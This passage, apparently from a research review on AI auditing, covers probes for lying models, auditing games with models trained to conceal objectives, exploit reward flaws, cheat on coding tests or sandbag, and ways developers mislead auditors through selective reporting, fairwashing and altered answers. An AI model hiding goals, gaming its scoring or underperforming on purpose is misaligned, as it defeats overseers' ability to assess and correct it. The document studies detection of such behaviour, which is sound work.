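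The result was different for the other models. For Gemma, 3,000 transcripts without a hidden layer worked about as well as 100 with one, a ratio of 30 to 1. For Llama and Qwen, adding transcripts could not make up for the lack of a hidden layer within the range tested. Qwen's model scored 0.884 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layer, but 0.983 with 100 transcripts and one layer. Even for Mistral, adding transcripts helped only up to a point, since no score without a hidden layer came close to the 0.961 reached with 3,000 transcripts and one layer.

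Auditors would struggle to use these rates in a negotiation. Researchers need every level of access and an answer key to draw the curves, and an auditor bargaining with a company has neither. The auditor could borrow a rate from an open model, but the study found a trade in only some of its four models. The rates also depend on the method. Goyal and colleagues describe their scores as a lower bound, because a better probe might get more out of the same information. Extra transcripts also need labels showing which replies are lies, which is often unknown in a real audit.

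### Finding a hidden objective

In all three tasks, the target of the probe was known in advance, but auditors often don't know what they are looking for. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested this harder situation with an auditing game. They trained a language model to pursue the objective of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its behaviour, and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective.

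*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four auditing teams succeeded. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model through an interface did not.

This result is often cited as evidence that deeper access improves audits, but it supports that claim only weakly. If access made no difference and one of the four teams failed by chance, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the black-box team. The successful teams also had both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell from the result how much each contributed. That matters because a company might be willing to share only one of them.

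Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. They planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, in each of 56 versions of the same language model, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated the models instead of human teams. In each configuration, it could chat with the model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

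With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all black-box and raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Each used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, which the agent did poorly on its own. The white-box tools, which read or changed the model's internals, did less well. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had weaker training against confessing, but made the agent slightly worse on models with stronger training against confessing.

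This result does not necessarily contradict the 2025 game, because the study partly measured the agent's skill. In one case, a white-box tool revealed that the model was representing the input and output formats of programming contests. This was a strong clue, because the hidden behaviour was to write code that cheated on its tests. The agent followed up with general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the behaviour. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model well behind the best ones available in late 2026, so a better investigator might get more from the same tools.

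Of the three successful black-box tools, one made the model continue a piece of raw text, another had it write the user's next message, and the third supplied the opening words of its answer. Consumer chat products do not usually allow all of this, so a company could promise "black-box access" and still rule out the methods that worked best. To prevent this, the agreement would also need to give the auditor control of the system prompt, the format of the conversation and the start of the reply.

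Another game tested whether auditors could spot sandbagging, in which a model hides its true ability during a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team five models, some of them built to underperform. The team classified one model correctly before it could train the models and two afterward. Black-box methods failed, while probes of the models' activations picked up a real signal but raised false alarms about harmless models.

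Two out of five is a poor result, but training on a single correct worked example was enough to restore the full performance of every sandbagging model. The classification went wrong because the same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

For many safety claims, the auditor does not need to know why a model initially failed to show a skill. If a little training enables a model to break into a company network, that casts doubt on the claim that it cannot, whether the model was hiding the skill or had never used it. The reason matters if the auditor wants to accuse the model or its developer of deception. Taylor and colleagues caution that sandbagging which arises on its own could be harder to remove than the kind they planted.

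### How far the results apply to real audits

Planted behaviours let researchers check an audit against a known answer, but they may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training a model on a narrow set of examples, which can leave obvious traces in its activations or damage its other abilities. In the study by Sheshadri and colleagues, the success rate averaged 51.3% across tools on test models built with the method that made auditing easiest, and 22.2% on those built with the method that made it hardest. On the hardest models, no tool beat plain chat by more than about 2 percentage points.

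In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted medical biases about patients' race, gender or age in language models and had an AI auditor investigate 163 of the models. All three white-box tools helped the auditor find the racial bias, but one of them made the auditor's findings on the age bias worse.

The results also varied with how well the models had kept their other abilities during training. Among models with the racial bias, a white-box tool uncovered more of the bias in those that had kept more of their medical knowledge. Among models with the gender bias, it uncovered less in those that had kept more of their conversational ability. These are correlations, so Wang and colleagues do not claim that the loss of ability caused the differences. But the variation is a good reason to distrust any single figure for the value of white-box access.

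The small classifiers in the fairness and manipulation tasks are even further from a frontier model. Each had five inputs and, going by the sizes of its layers, 865 parameters. The largest probes had 100,000 or more, making them over a hundred times the size of the classifiers they were checking. In a frontier audit, the probe would be smaller than the model. The fairness result probably still applies to larger systems, because it follows from how averages work. The manipulation result is less certain to apply, since nobody knows whether the useful information would be in the same layers of a large language model.

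These experiments also tested computing power only in a narrow sense, as a larger probe that can analyse the same answers in more detail. An auditor of a frontier model mostly needs computing power to run the model itself, for example through hundreds of long hacking attempts. The finding that computing power helped little with lies and manipulation therefore does not justify giving auditors a small computing budget.

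The largest gap in the evidence concerns documents and interviews, which Goyal and colleagues did not vary. They suggest that later studies could add training data, internal documentation, deployment logs and the length of the audit. Until someone does, there are no measurements comparing how much an audit gains from access to, say, a hidden layer with how much it gains from a list of the developer's internal tests.

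In some cases there may be no rate to measure, because testing the model cannot produce the finding. If another team at the company once got the model into the network, an auditor with enough time and luck might rediscover the method by testing, but no number of queries will show that the company knew about it and left it out of its disclosure. Evaluators who work inside a company can get model access, documents and conversations with staff together. This helps the audit but makes it hard to tell which kind of access produced a finding.

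Goyal and colleagues recommend that audit rules specify the access, data and computing power needed for each purpose, rather than access alone. That fits their evidence, since an auditor checking for discrimination mainly needs more queries, while one checking for swapped responses needs to see inside the model. The rules would still have to allow for differences between models. A regulator who had studied only Gemma might decide that the text of the replies was enough to detect lies, which would leave auditors of Mistral's model with a much weaker test.

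## How does leaving information out distort an audit?

A developer can mislead an auditor without making a false statement. It can report only the results that favour its claim, or report a true result without the context that shows how little it means. It can also supply evidence from a system other than the one its customers use. A developer can do these things without bad intent. For example, a team that reruns a test until the result looks right may sincerely believe that it is fixing the test.

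### Reporting only the best result

Suppose the developer in the network example runs ten batches of 40 break-in attempts, each with slightly different instructions, and gives the auditor only one batch, in which every attempt failed. If the model succeeds once in 20 attempts, each batch has about a 13% chance (0.95^40) of containing no successes, and there is about a 75% chance that at least one of the ten batches contains none. The developer will probably have a batch with no successes to show, even though the model should break in about 20 times over the 400 attempts. An auditor can calculate an upper limit on the success rate from 40 straight failures only if nobody picked those 40 after seeing the results.

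The same thing happens with scores. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants of a model, and each score is the true quality plus a random error with standard deviation σ. Any single score is right on average, but the highest of the 27 is about 2σ too high on average, because it is the one with the largest error. This inflation grows slowly with the number of variants, from about 1.5σ for the best of 10 scores to about 2.5σ for the best of 100.

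Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Users of the site see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models, and found that the operators let some companies test several unreleased variants at once and publish the score of only one. Google tested 10 variants between January and March 2025, while the researchers saw no private variants from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the ranking and believed that the site was showing its models to users too rarely.

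To measure the benefit of private testing, the researchers entered two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

The identical copies' scores each had a margin of error of about 21 points either way, so the 2σ can be converted to points. If those margins were the usual 95% intervals, σ was about 11 points, and a company that published the best of 27 equally good variants would gain about 22 points from luck alone. Singh and colleagues give larger but inconsistent figures from a simulation, about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another.

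LMArena, which runs the ranking, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said the simulated gains depended on a variance the researchers had chosen arbitrarily, and that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. By its own analysis, private testing added about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and the gain shrank towards zero as new users voted. It also said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could use it.

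LMArena was right about the simulation. The two sides disagree less about the size of the effect than it seems. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so three times as many votes would cut the 22 points to about 13, near LMArena's figure. The overlapping margins do not count against the researchers, because a company that picks its best score is exploiting noise, which produces different scores even for identical models.

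LMArena also argued that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that helping companies find their best model is good. This is partly true. If the variants differ in quality with a standard deviation of 11 points, the same as the random error, the best of 27 scores will be about 31 points above the average variant. On average, half of that lead is real and half is luck, but no one can tell the split from the score alone.

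Fresh votes can separate the two because they played no part in choosing the winner. LMArena promised to mark a company's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in if the company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the site, now called Arena, still lets companies test several variants privately and sends the results only to them. If a company releases one of these models, its score stays preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive.

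An auditor can use the same remedy by testing the chosen model on new tasks. That corrects an inflated score but does not recover the results the developer left out. Those results may not matter much in a chatbot ranking, because nobody will use the rejected variants, but in a safety audit they can be the most important evidence. If a rejected variant broke into the network, the released model, which is closely related to it, may need only a little more training to do the same.

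Choosing among models can also change decisions about individual people. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 models on each of four standard datasets. They kept only models whose prediction error was at most 1% worse than that of a reference model chosen in good faith. For 48.5% of the loan applicants in a German credit dataset, at least one of these models reversed the reference model's decision. The figure was 38.4% for criminal defendants in Florida, and 12.8% and 4.6% in the other two datasets. A lender facing a complaint could therefore often find a similarly accurate model that matched the decision it had already made. Adding further performance and fairness checks lowered the German figure only to 35.0%.

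The researchers could steer overall findings in the same way. Using their reference model, they attributed 32% of the risk of extreme wildfire growth in California to climate change. By choosing among models of nearly equal accuracy, they could lower that estimate to −11% or raise it to 48%.

An auditor with full access to the chosen model still can't detect this kind of selection. The auditor can repeat the training with the same data and code and get the same model, because the developer faked nothing. Chou and colleagues conclude that the auditor would need pre-registration, in which the developer commits in advance to which models it will train and how it will choose between them. They examined 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards in fields from hiring to bank lending, and found no field that requires this.

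### Withholding the context of a true result

Weak elicitation is probably the easiest way to make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can break into a network, then learns that it failed all 40 attempts. If the testers used good tools and gave the model plenty of time, a capable model might have only a 5% chance of failing every attempt, and the auditor's estimate should fall to about 5%. If the testers gave it no tools and stopped it after a few steps, a capable model might have an 80% chance of failing every attempt, and the estimate should fall only to 44%. The developer can truthfully report "0 out of 40" in both cases. An auditor who assumes the test was strong when it was weak will put the risk at about 5% instead of 44%.

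Information about training can change what a good score means in the same way. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned models on different mixtures of data and tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions resembling those that Chatbot Arena's users ask. Raising the share of Chatbot Arena data from zero to 70% raised the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought little benefit on other tasks. Someone who saw only the two win rates might conclude that the second model was far more capable overall. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge, so the experiment does not show that a model would gain as much on the live ranking. The objection is fair, but an auditor would still need to know about the training data to interpret the ArenaHard score.

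Context includes timing, since testing only the final checkpoint cannot show whether a worrying behaviour appeared earlier in training. Missing context can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. For example, a report might omit that the practice network the model attacked had no active defenders. Developers have less reason to leave out details that make their models look safer.

There is little direct evidence on how often missing context has changed an auditor's conclusion, but there is better evidence on how often published reports omit it. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on leading models, published by developers and outside evaluators between October 2023 and February 2025. It scored each report's coverage of a subject as 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account.

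| What the report should explain | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| The assumptions behind the test | 0.56 |
| The evaluators' access and resources | 0.35 |
| How the evaluators were chosen and paid | 0.15 |

The reports usually described the test, but often didn't show whether the evaluators had the means to find anything. Only some described the scaffolding in detail. The scores measure what was published, so the evaluators may have known much more. The scores also don't show why information was missing. A report may omit the time limit because the limit was embarrassing, because a contract required the omission, or because nobody thought to mention it.

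### Evidence that does not come from the real system

In April 2025, Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick appeared on Chatbot Arena in a version that differed from the one Meta released, so the genuine votes it received were for a different model. Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena now requires companies seeking an early listing to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they intend to release, and removes the model from the ranking if it turns out to differ.

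A developer can also give the auditor an explanation of a system instead of the system itself. Some AI models are too complicated for a person to follow, so companies explain them with a simpler model that makes similar decisions, such as a short list of if-then rules. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) showed how a dishonest company could use this practice to make an unfair model look fair. The paper's program collects the real model's decisions on a set of people and searches for short rule lists that reproduce them, penalizing any list that treats two groups differently. It produces many candidates, and the company can show the auditor whichever one it prefers.

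The stand-in used to explain a model can be much fairer than the model itself while matching nearly all of its decisions. Suppose a lender's model approves 60 out of 100 men and 45 out of 100 women. If the stand-in approves eight more women and otherwise makes the same decisions, the gap falls from 15 percentage points to 7. The stand-in still agrees with the real model on 192 of the 200 applicants, or 96%.

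Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found agreement nearly this high on real data. Their explanations had less than half the unfairness of the models they were supposed to explain, yet still matched more than 81% to 96% of the models' decisions, depending on the dataset. The match was about as good for people the explanation had not been designed around, and for other models trained on the same task. An auditor therefore cannot detect fairwashing just by checking how well the explanation matches the model, and has to measure the fairness of the real model's decisions.

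That works only if the decisions the auditor sees are real, and a company that recognises the auditor's queries can answer them differently from other people's. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public ad library for scam advertisements. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names the regulators used, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted the ads that came up. The regulators' searches then returned fewer scam ads than other searches would have.

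A company can fake the result of a fairness audit by changing very few answers. In a group of *n* people, changing the answer for one person moves the group's approval rate by 1/*n*. Hiding an excess gap *g* therefore takes at least *g* × *n* changes, where *n* is the size of the smaller group in the audit. With 400 queries divided equally between two groups, hiding an excess gap of one percentage point takes 0.01 × 200 = 2 changes. If the same 400 queries are divided unequally, it can take fewer.

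An auditor can try to catch this by including questions to which it already knows the system's real answer, for example because it asked them earlier through the public product. A few such questions help little. Suppose the auditor includes five, and the company has an 80% chance of failing to recognise each one. By the formula that Godinot and colleagues use, the chance of detecting that two of 400 answers were changed is 1 − (1 − 0.8 × 2/400)^5, or about 2%.

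The proposed remedy is to hide which answers count. The company commits to answers for, say, 2,000 people, and the auditor uses a cryptographic method to read 400 of them without revealing which 400. The company then has to make the whole set look fair, with some margin in case the auditor's sample happens to look less fair. By the paper's formula, the company could pass with 95% probability by changing 220 of the 2,000 answers, and the auditor would detect that about 37% of the time using the five known questions. In tests on three real datasets, the method often roughly doubled the chance of detection. But where the smaller group made up only 8% of the data, that chance was still very low, even with 50 known questions.

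These figures may make the method look stronger than it is. Making 220 changes gives the company a 95% chance of passing, but a company willing to take more risk could make fewer. In this example, 10 changes would bring the gap in the full set down to the permitted level and give the company roughly an even chance of passing. The cryptography also does not prove that the answers came from the model customers use. Only the questions with known answers test that.

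### The limits of auditing by query

Some of the theory on this problem concerns a company that answers every query honestly and then changes its model. In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) call an audit "manipulation-proof" if its finding would stay roughly correct after any such change that preserves the model's answers to the auditor's queries. The auditor could detect other changes by repeating the queries.

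This gives less protection when the model is more flexible. If the company can use only a very simple rule, such as a single income threshold, a few answers nearly determine all the others. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) considers the opposite extreme, a type of model that can fit any pattern of answers. It proves that no strategy for choosing questions can then beat picking them at random, because each answer reveals nothing about the rest. Its experiments confirmed that more flexible models were harder to audit robustly. This is a problem for audits of large neural networks, which are very flexible. Random sampling still gives a sound estimate for the model that answered the questions, but little assurance about a model that replaces it.

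Chou and colleagues showed this flexibility by editing trained models directly. In the four datasets described above, for all but one person in the validation data, they could reverse that person's decision while leaving the model's other predictions on the training and validation data unchanged and its overall accuracy almost the same. An auditor could not detect such an edit through queries alone, but could detect it by rerunning the training code on the training data, which produces the original model.

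Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much unfairness a company can always add after passing an audit. Suppose a lender decides on 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and approves 60% of the men and 45% of the women. It can widen the gap by approving any of the 400 men it refused or refusing any of the 450 women it approved, which makes 850 possible changes. If the auditor has recorded the decisions for 400 of these 850 people, the company can still change the other 450. Each change adds 0.1 percentage points to the gap, so the gap can grow from 15 points to 60. A larger audit leaves the company fewer decisions to change, but the auditor would have to cover all 850 people to stop it from widening the gap at all.

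That is a worst case, which assumes that the company can change any decision the auditor has not recorded and does not care how the changes affect its business. When Verma and colleagues limited the company to ordinary types of model, it could not add as much unfairness as the formula allows.

Auditors can be harder to mislead if they already know some of the correct answers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) studies an auditor who has a set of cases with known correct answers and becomes suspicious if the company makes more mistakes on them than a good model would. The auditor has to keep these cases secret, because a company that knows what the auditor considers plausible can always give answers that look both fair and honest.

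Even with secret cases, companies in the experiments could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. When the researchers increased the audit from 100 cases to 5,000, the gap a company could hide fell to zero in only one of four settings, where the task was to decide whether a person in a photograph was smiling. Good models make few mistakes on such an easy task, so manipulated answers stand out. On harder tasks, a company can pass off its manipulation as ordinary error even when the sample is larger.

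Nearly all of these results are about models that make yes-or-no decisions and one measure of fairness. They probably understate the difficulty of auditing a frontier model, which has far more possible inputs. They also assume that the auditor can only send queries. Such an auditor cannot see the hidden layers that helped Goyal and colleagues detect swapped responses, and has no fingerprints of the weights to reveal a later change of model.

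### What does silence tell an auditor?

An auditor who receives no result for an obvious test has to decide what that means. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that silence should be very revealing. Suppose many developers have whole-number safety scores spread evenly from 1 to 10, and each can either prove its score or say nothing. If all of them stayed silent, an auditor would assume the average, 5.5, so every developer with a 6 or more would do better to disclose. The rest would then have scores of 1 to 5, averaging 3, so those with a 4 or 5 would disclose too. This would continue until only the developers with a score of 1 were left, and they would gain nothing by disclosing. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked perfectly, auditors would not need disclosure rules, because they could treat every silence as the worst possible result.

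The unravelling argument holds only if developers can prove their scores at no cost and the auditor knows that each developer has a score. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling can fail when the auditor doesn't know this. If some developers never ran the test, a developer with bad results can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them.

The effect is easy to calculate. Let *p* be the prior chance that a perfect test would give a bad result, and *q* the chance that the developer ran it. Developers disclose good results and hide bad ones. The auditor therefore hears nothing if the developer did not run the test, which has probability 1 − *q*, or ran it and got a bad result, which has probability *qp*. Given silence, the chance of a bad result is

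*p* / (1 − *q* + *qp*).

With *p* = 0.2, this is easiest to see by imagining 1,000 developers, 200 of whom have a model that would do badly.

| Chance that the test was run (*q*) | Developers who disclose a good result | Silent developers | Chance of a bad result, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 600 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 720 | 280 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 800 | 200 | 1 |

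The developers of the 200 bad models are always silent, but the number of silent developers with good models varies. At *q* = 0.5, an auditor who treated silence as proof of a bad result would be wrong about two-thirds of the silent developers, and one who ignored silence would estimate the risk at 20% when it was 33%. The right inference depends on *q*, which the auditor usually has to guess.

If developers had to disclose which tests they ran, an auditor could tell a withheld bad result from a test that was never run, even if developers could still withhold the results. At *q* = 0.5, the 600 silent developers would split into 100 who ran the test and 500 who did not. Developers with good results would still disclose them, so the auditor would know that all of the 100 had bad results. The auditor would also know that the risk for each of the 500 was still 20%.

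Such a duty would also give developers a reason not to run tests they expected to fail. If auditors and regulators accepted a 20% risk, a developer could avoid a bad result by not running the test. The duty would therefore work better if every developer also had to run a set list of tests, or could not claim safety in an area it had not tested. It would also need to define a test clearly, or a developer could call the batches with break-ins "pilot runs" and not report them. Registering each test before running it would make this harder, for the same reason that Chou and colleagues want developers to commit in advance to how they will choose a model.

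Developers sometimes keep good results secret too, for security or commercial reasons. Suppose the public knows that a developer ran the test, and that developers withhold a quarter of good results for such reasons. Out of 1,000 developers who ran it, 200 would be silent about a bad result and 200 about a good one, so silence would mean only a 50% chance of bad news. These reasons are weaker when an auditor has agreed to keep the developer's secrets, so a refusal gives the auditor more reason to suspect bad news than a redaction gives the public. The public may not even know that a developer refused. METR's early-2026 pilot, for example, let companies leave without public notice, so a company's absence from the report could mean that it had withdrawn or that it had never joined.

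People may not draw the right conclusion from silence, even when it should be revealing. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, reports laboratory experiments that tested this. One player saw a secret number and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing, and the other player then guessed the number. Guessers earned more for being accurate, while the players who knew the number earned more when the guess was high.

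In theory, every player except those with the lowest number should have revealed their number, but players revealed high numbers and often hid low ones. Hiding low numbers worked because the guessers were not sceptical enough and tended to guess too high when they heard nothing. On average, the players who stayed silent had correctly predicted how the guessers would respond. Guessers became more sceptical when they repeatedly learned what the hidden numbers were.

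The guessers knew that the other player always had a number, so Dye's objection does not explain their mistake. An auditor may be unsure whether a result exists and also interpret its absence too generously. Professional auditors should be more suspicious than laboratory volunteers, but they rarely get the feedback that helped the volunteers, because a developer that successfully hides a bad result does not reveal it afterwards. An explicit list of tests would help here as well, because an auditor is less likely to overlook a withheld result when the list says "run, result withheld" next to the test's name than when the test is missing altogether.

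## How are the completeness, accuracy and clarity of documentation measured?

A list of required tests makes a withheld result easier to notice. Several research groups have used similar lists to assess whole documents, breaking a broad quality such as completeness into questions that a reader can answer one at a time. They mostly score what companies publish, so a low score does not show that an auditor received too little information. But an auditor could ask the same questions about confidential documents.

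### Turning qualities into questions

The most detailed scheme comes from the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin. It scores the public summaries of training data that EU law requires from developers of general-purpose AI models. Developers fill in a template with fields for public datasets, private datasets, websites they crawled, user data, and synthetic (AI-generated) data.

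Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, describe how the Lab chose what to measure. They compared seven earlier studies of what makes technical documents or data good, found 16 qualities that at least three of the studies used, and kept six. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a "transparency" score, and accessibility and comprehension make up a "usefulness" score.

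The researchers then split the template into single pieces of information and wrote 242 questions about them, each belonging to one quality. Every question has a weight from 1 to 25, according to how much a missing or bad answer would matter. These examples, slightly reworded, come from the AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology*:

| Quality | Question | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Does the summary list the most relevant internet domains crawled? | 25 |
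| Completeness | Does it include every large public dataset the developer used? | 20 |
| Correctness | Is the list of domains accurate? | 25 |
| Clarity | Does it give the specific version of each dataset? | 20 |
| Consistency | Does each dataset's name match the dataset it links to? | 20 |
| Accessibility | Is there a link for each dataset? | 20 |
| Comprehension | Could someone without detailed technical knowledge understand how the crawler behaves? | 10 |

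An answer scores 1 if it is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is missing or inadequate. The scorer multiplies each score by the question's weight, adds up the results and divides the total by the maximum the summary could have earned. Questions that do not apply are excluded. A final score of 95% or more gets an A+, and a score below 25% gets an F.

Developers don't earn points just by filling in a field. In a document about its Phi-4 model, Microsoft responded to a question about whether it had trained on public data by writing, "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The document scored under 4% for transparency and zero for usefulness on public data sources.

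The method still depends on judgement. The Lab chose the weights through discussion, and Blankvoort and colleagues acknowledge that they had not yet tested the scheme with the people it is meant to serve, such as copyright holders. One researcher scored the first five documents and another verified the scores. They recorded no disagreements, but this is weak evidence of reliability because the second researcher was working from the first one's scores. Independent scoring would have shown how often two careful readers differ. The Lab's transparency scores for those five documents have since changed by up to three points, so small differences between companies' scores mean little.

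### How companies scored

In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found only four summaries, plus the Phi-4 document, which resembled one. They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page listed 80 summaries, 64 of which the Lab had scored. It also listed 46 models that the Lab believed should have a summary but did not. The table gives the results for selected companies, from the Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings*.

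| Developer | Summaries scored | Transparency (%) | Usefulness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | 94–97 | 97 |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | 86–90 | 96–97 |
| Bria AI | 2 | 85–86 | 95–96 |
| Hugging Face | 1 | 81 | 85 |
| Amazon | 1 | 71 | 62 |
| NVIDIA | 2 | 62–75 | 70–73 |
| OpenAI | 6 | 64–69 | 42–47 |
| Google | 2 | 60–61 | 53 |
| xAI | 2 | 57–71 | 51–55 |
| Anthropic | 8 | 57–60 | 48–49 |
| Mistral | 5 | 54–58 | 58 |
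| Meta | 3 | 53 | 48–49 |
| ByteDance | 4 | 51–54 | 39–44 |
| Microsoft | 8 | 32–71 | 24–50 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 43 | 41 |
| Midjourney | 1 | 38 | 45 |

The highest scores went to small or openly developed projects, partly because some of them had less to disclose. Bria AI, for example, trains only on licensed data, and the template requires relatively little information about such data. But this doesn't explain the whole gap. All the leading developers in the table use public datasets, and in the section on those datasets, the Swiss AI Initiative scored 100% for transparency with its Apertus model, OpenAI 46% with GPT-6 Astra and Google 6% with Gemini 3 Pro.

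Large companies tended to lose points for giving general answers. The AI Accountability Lab found that OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 followed the template's structure but often gave high-level information where the template encouraged detail. The most heavily weighted field, which covers the domains a developer crawled, is an example. In Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the entry lists types of website, such as document-sharing and maths sites, and adds that the data included "top-level domains such as .com, .org, and .net". The entry in OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives categories such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals". Neither entry names any websites, so a newspaper could not use either to check whether the company had crawled its articles.

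These two summaries were typical. As of August, no provider had named the websites it crawled, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Most said they had used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, but not which version, so nobody could look up which pages the model had trained on. The Lab also objected to phrases such as "may use", which leave readers unsure whether the company did something or only reserved the right to.

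Because the scheme follows the template, a perfect score would show only that a company had answered the template's questions well. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticises the template for accepting broad ranges instead of precise figures for the size and make-up of datasets. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI both ticked the box for "more than 10 trillion" tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word). That answer is complete, but it would be equally true of a model trained on 11 trillion tokens or 100 trillion.

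### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scores companies on 100 indicators. A company gets one point for each indicator it discloses enough to satisfy. The 2025 edition scored 13 companies in 15 areas, including data acquisition, access to models and monitoring after release (Stanford University, 2025).

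One indicator measures whether a developer discloses how it acquires the data for its model. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* awards the point and quotes the passage it relied on, in which Anthropic listed public web pages, data from third parties, paid contractors, users who had opted in, and data it generated itself. Quoting the passage lets readers check the scorers' judgement. But under yes-or-no scoring, a bare list like this one would get the same score as a full account of how much data came from each source.

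The average score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* page reports that Mistral's score fell 37 points from 2024 to 2025, Meta's 29 and OpenAI's 14. Among the six companies scored in all three years, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to fifth and sixth in 2025.

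Some of the decline reflects real changes in what companies published. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model, and Google published its documents for Gemini 2.5 late. But the 2025 edition also introduced new indicators and added companies, so the fall in the average overstates or understates the change by an unknown amount. Comparing a single company's scores between editions removes the effect of the added companies, but not of the new indicators.

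The index attributes the wide range of scores mainly to how much each company prioritizes transparency. IBM satisfied six indicators that no other company did, which shows that disclosing those facts is possible, though doing so may burden a frontier developer more than it burdened IBM because their businesses and secrets differ. Across the industry, companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use their models and how those models affect society.

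A company's rank can depend heavily on which documents the scorers look at. IBM scored 95 in the index but appears four times on the AI Accountability Lab's list of models without an EU summary. An auditor choosing what to request would therefore learn more from the individual answers than from either overall score.

### Audit Cards for evaluation reports

Staufer and colleagues apply a similar approach to reports on tests of AI models. Their "audit card" is a template and checklist for the context that readers need to interpret a result. It can be a separate document or part of an existing report. They based it on 25 earlier papers and refined it by interviewing experts.

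The card asks evaluators to justify their choices, state their assumptions and acknowledge the limitations of their work. They should do this for six subjects:

- who the evaluators were, including their expertise and background
- what they tested, including the version of the model and the tools it had
- how they tested it, and how to interpret the scores
- what access, time, money and computing power they had
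- how the developer chose and paid them, and any conflicts of interest or contractual limits
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can send corrections.

The checklist turns these into specific questions for evaluators to answer, such as how long the whole evaluation took, whether a nondisclosure agreement limited them, and which changes to the system would make their findings obsolete.

Of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues scored, only 7 specified the resources the evaluators had. Only 3 gave any details about selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and these details were usually about people hired to provide a human comparison rather than the evaluators. No report explained what would make its findings obsolete.

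Average scores across all subjects ranged from 0.22 out of 2, for reports on a Mistral model and DeepSeek's R1, to 1.44, for Google's paper on Gemini 1.5. Four Google documents scored from 0.56 to 1.44, so a company's reputation is a poor guide to any one report. An evaluation developer at an AI company told the researchers that reports omit details about the evaluators partly for lack of time and partly because people believe the technical details are enough to show the work's quality.

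Existing rules do little to correct this. Staufer and colleagues examined 21 laws, standards, declarations and company policies. Eight addressed reporting on the integrity of the process, such as conflicts of interest, but only two addressed reporting on the evaluators' access and resources.

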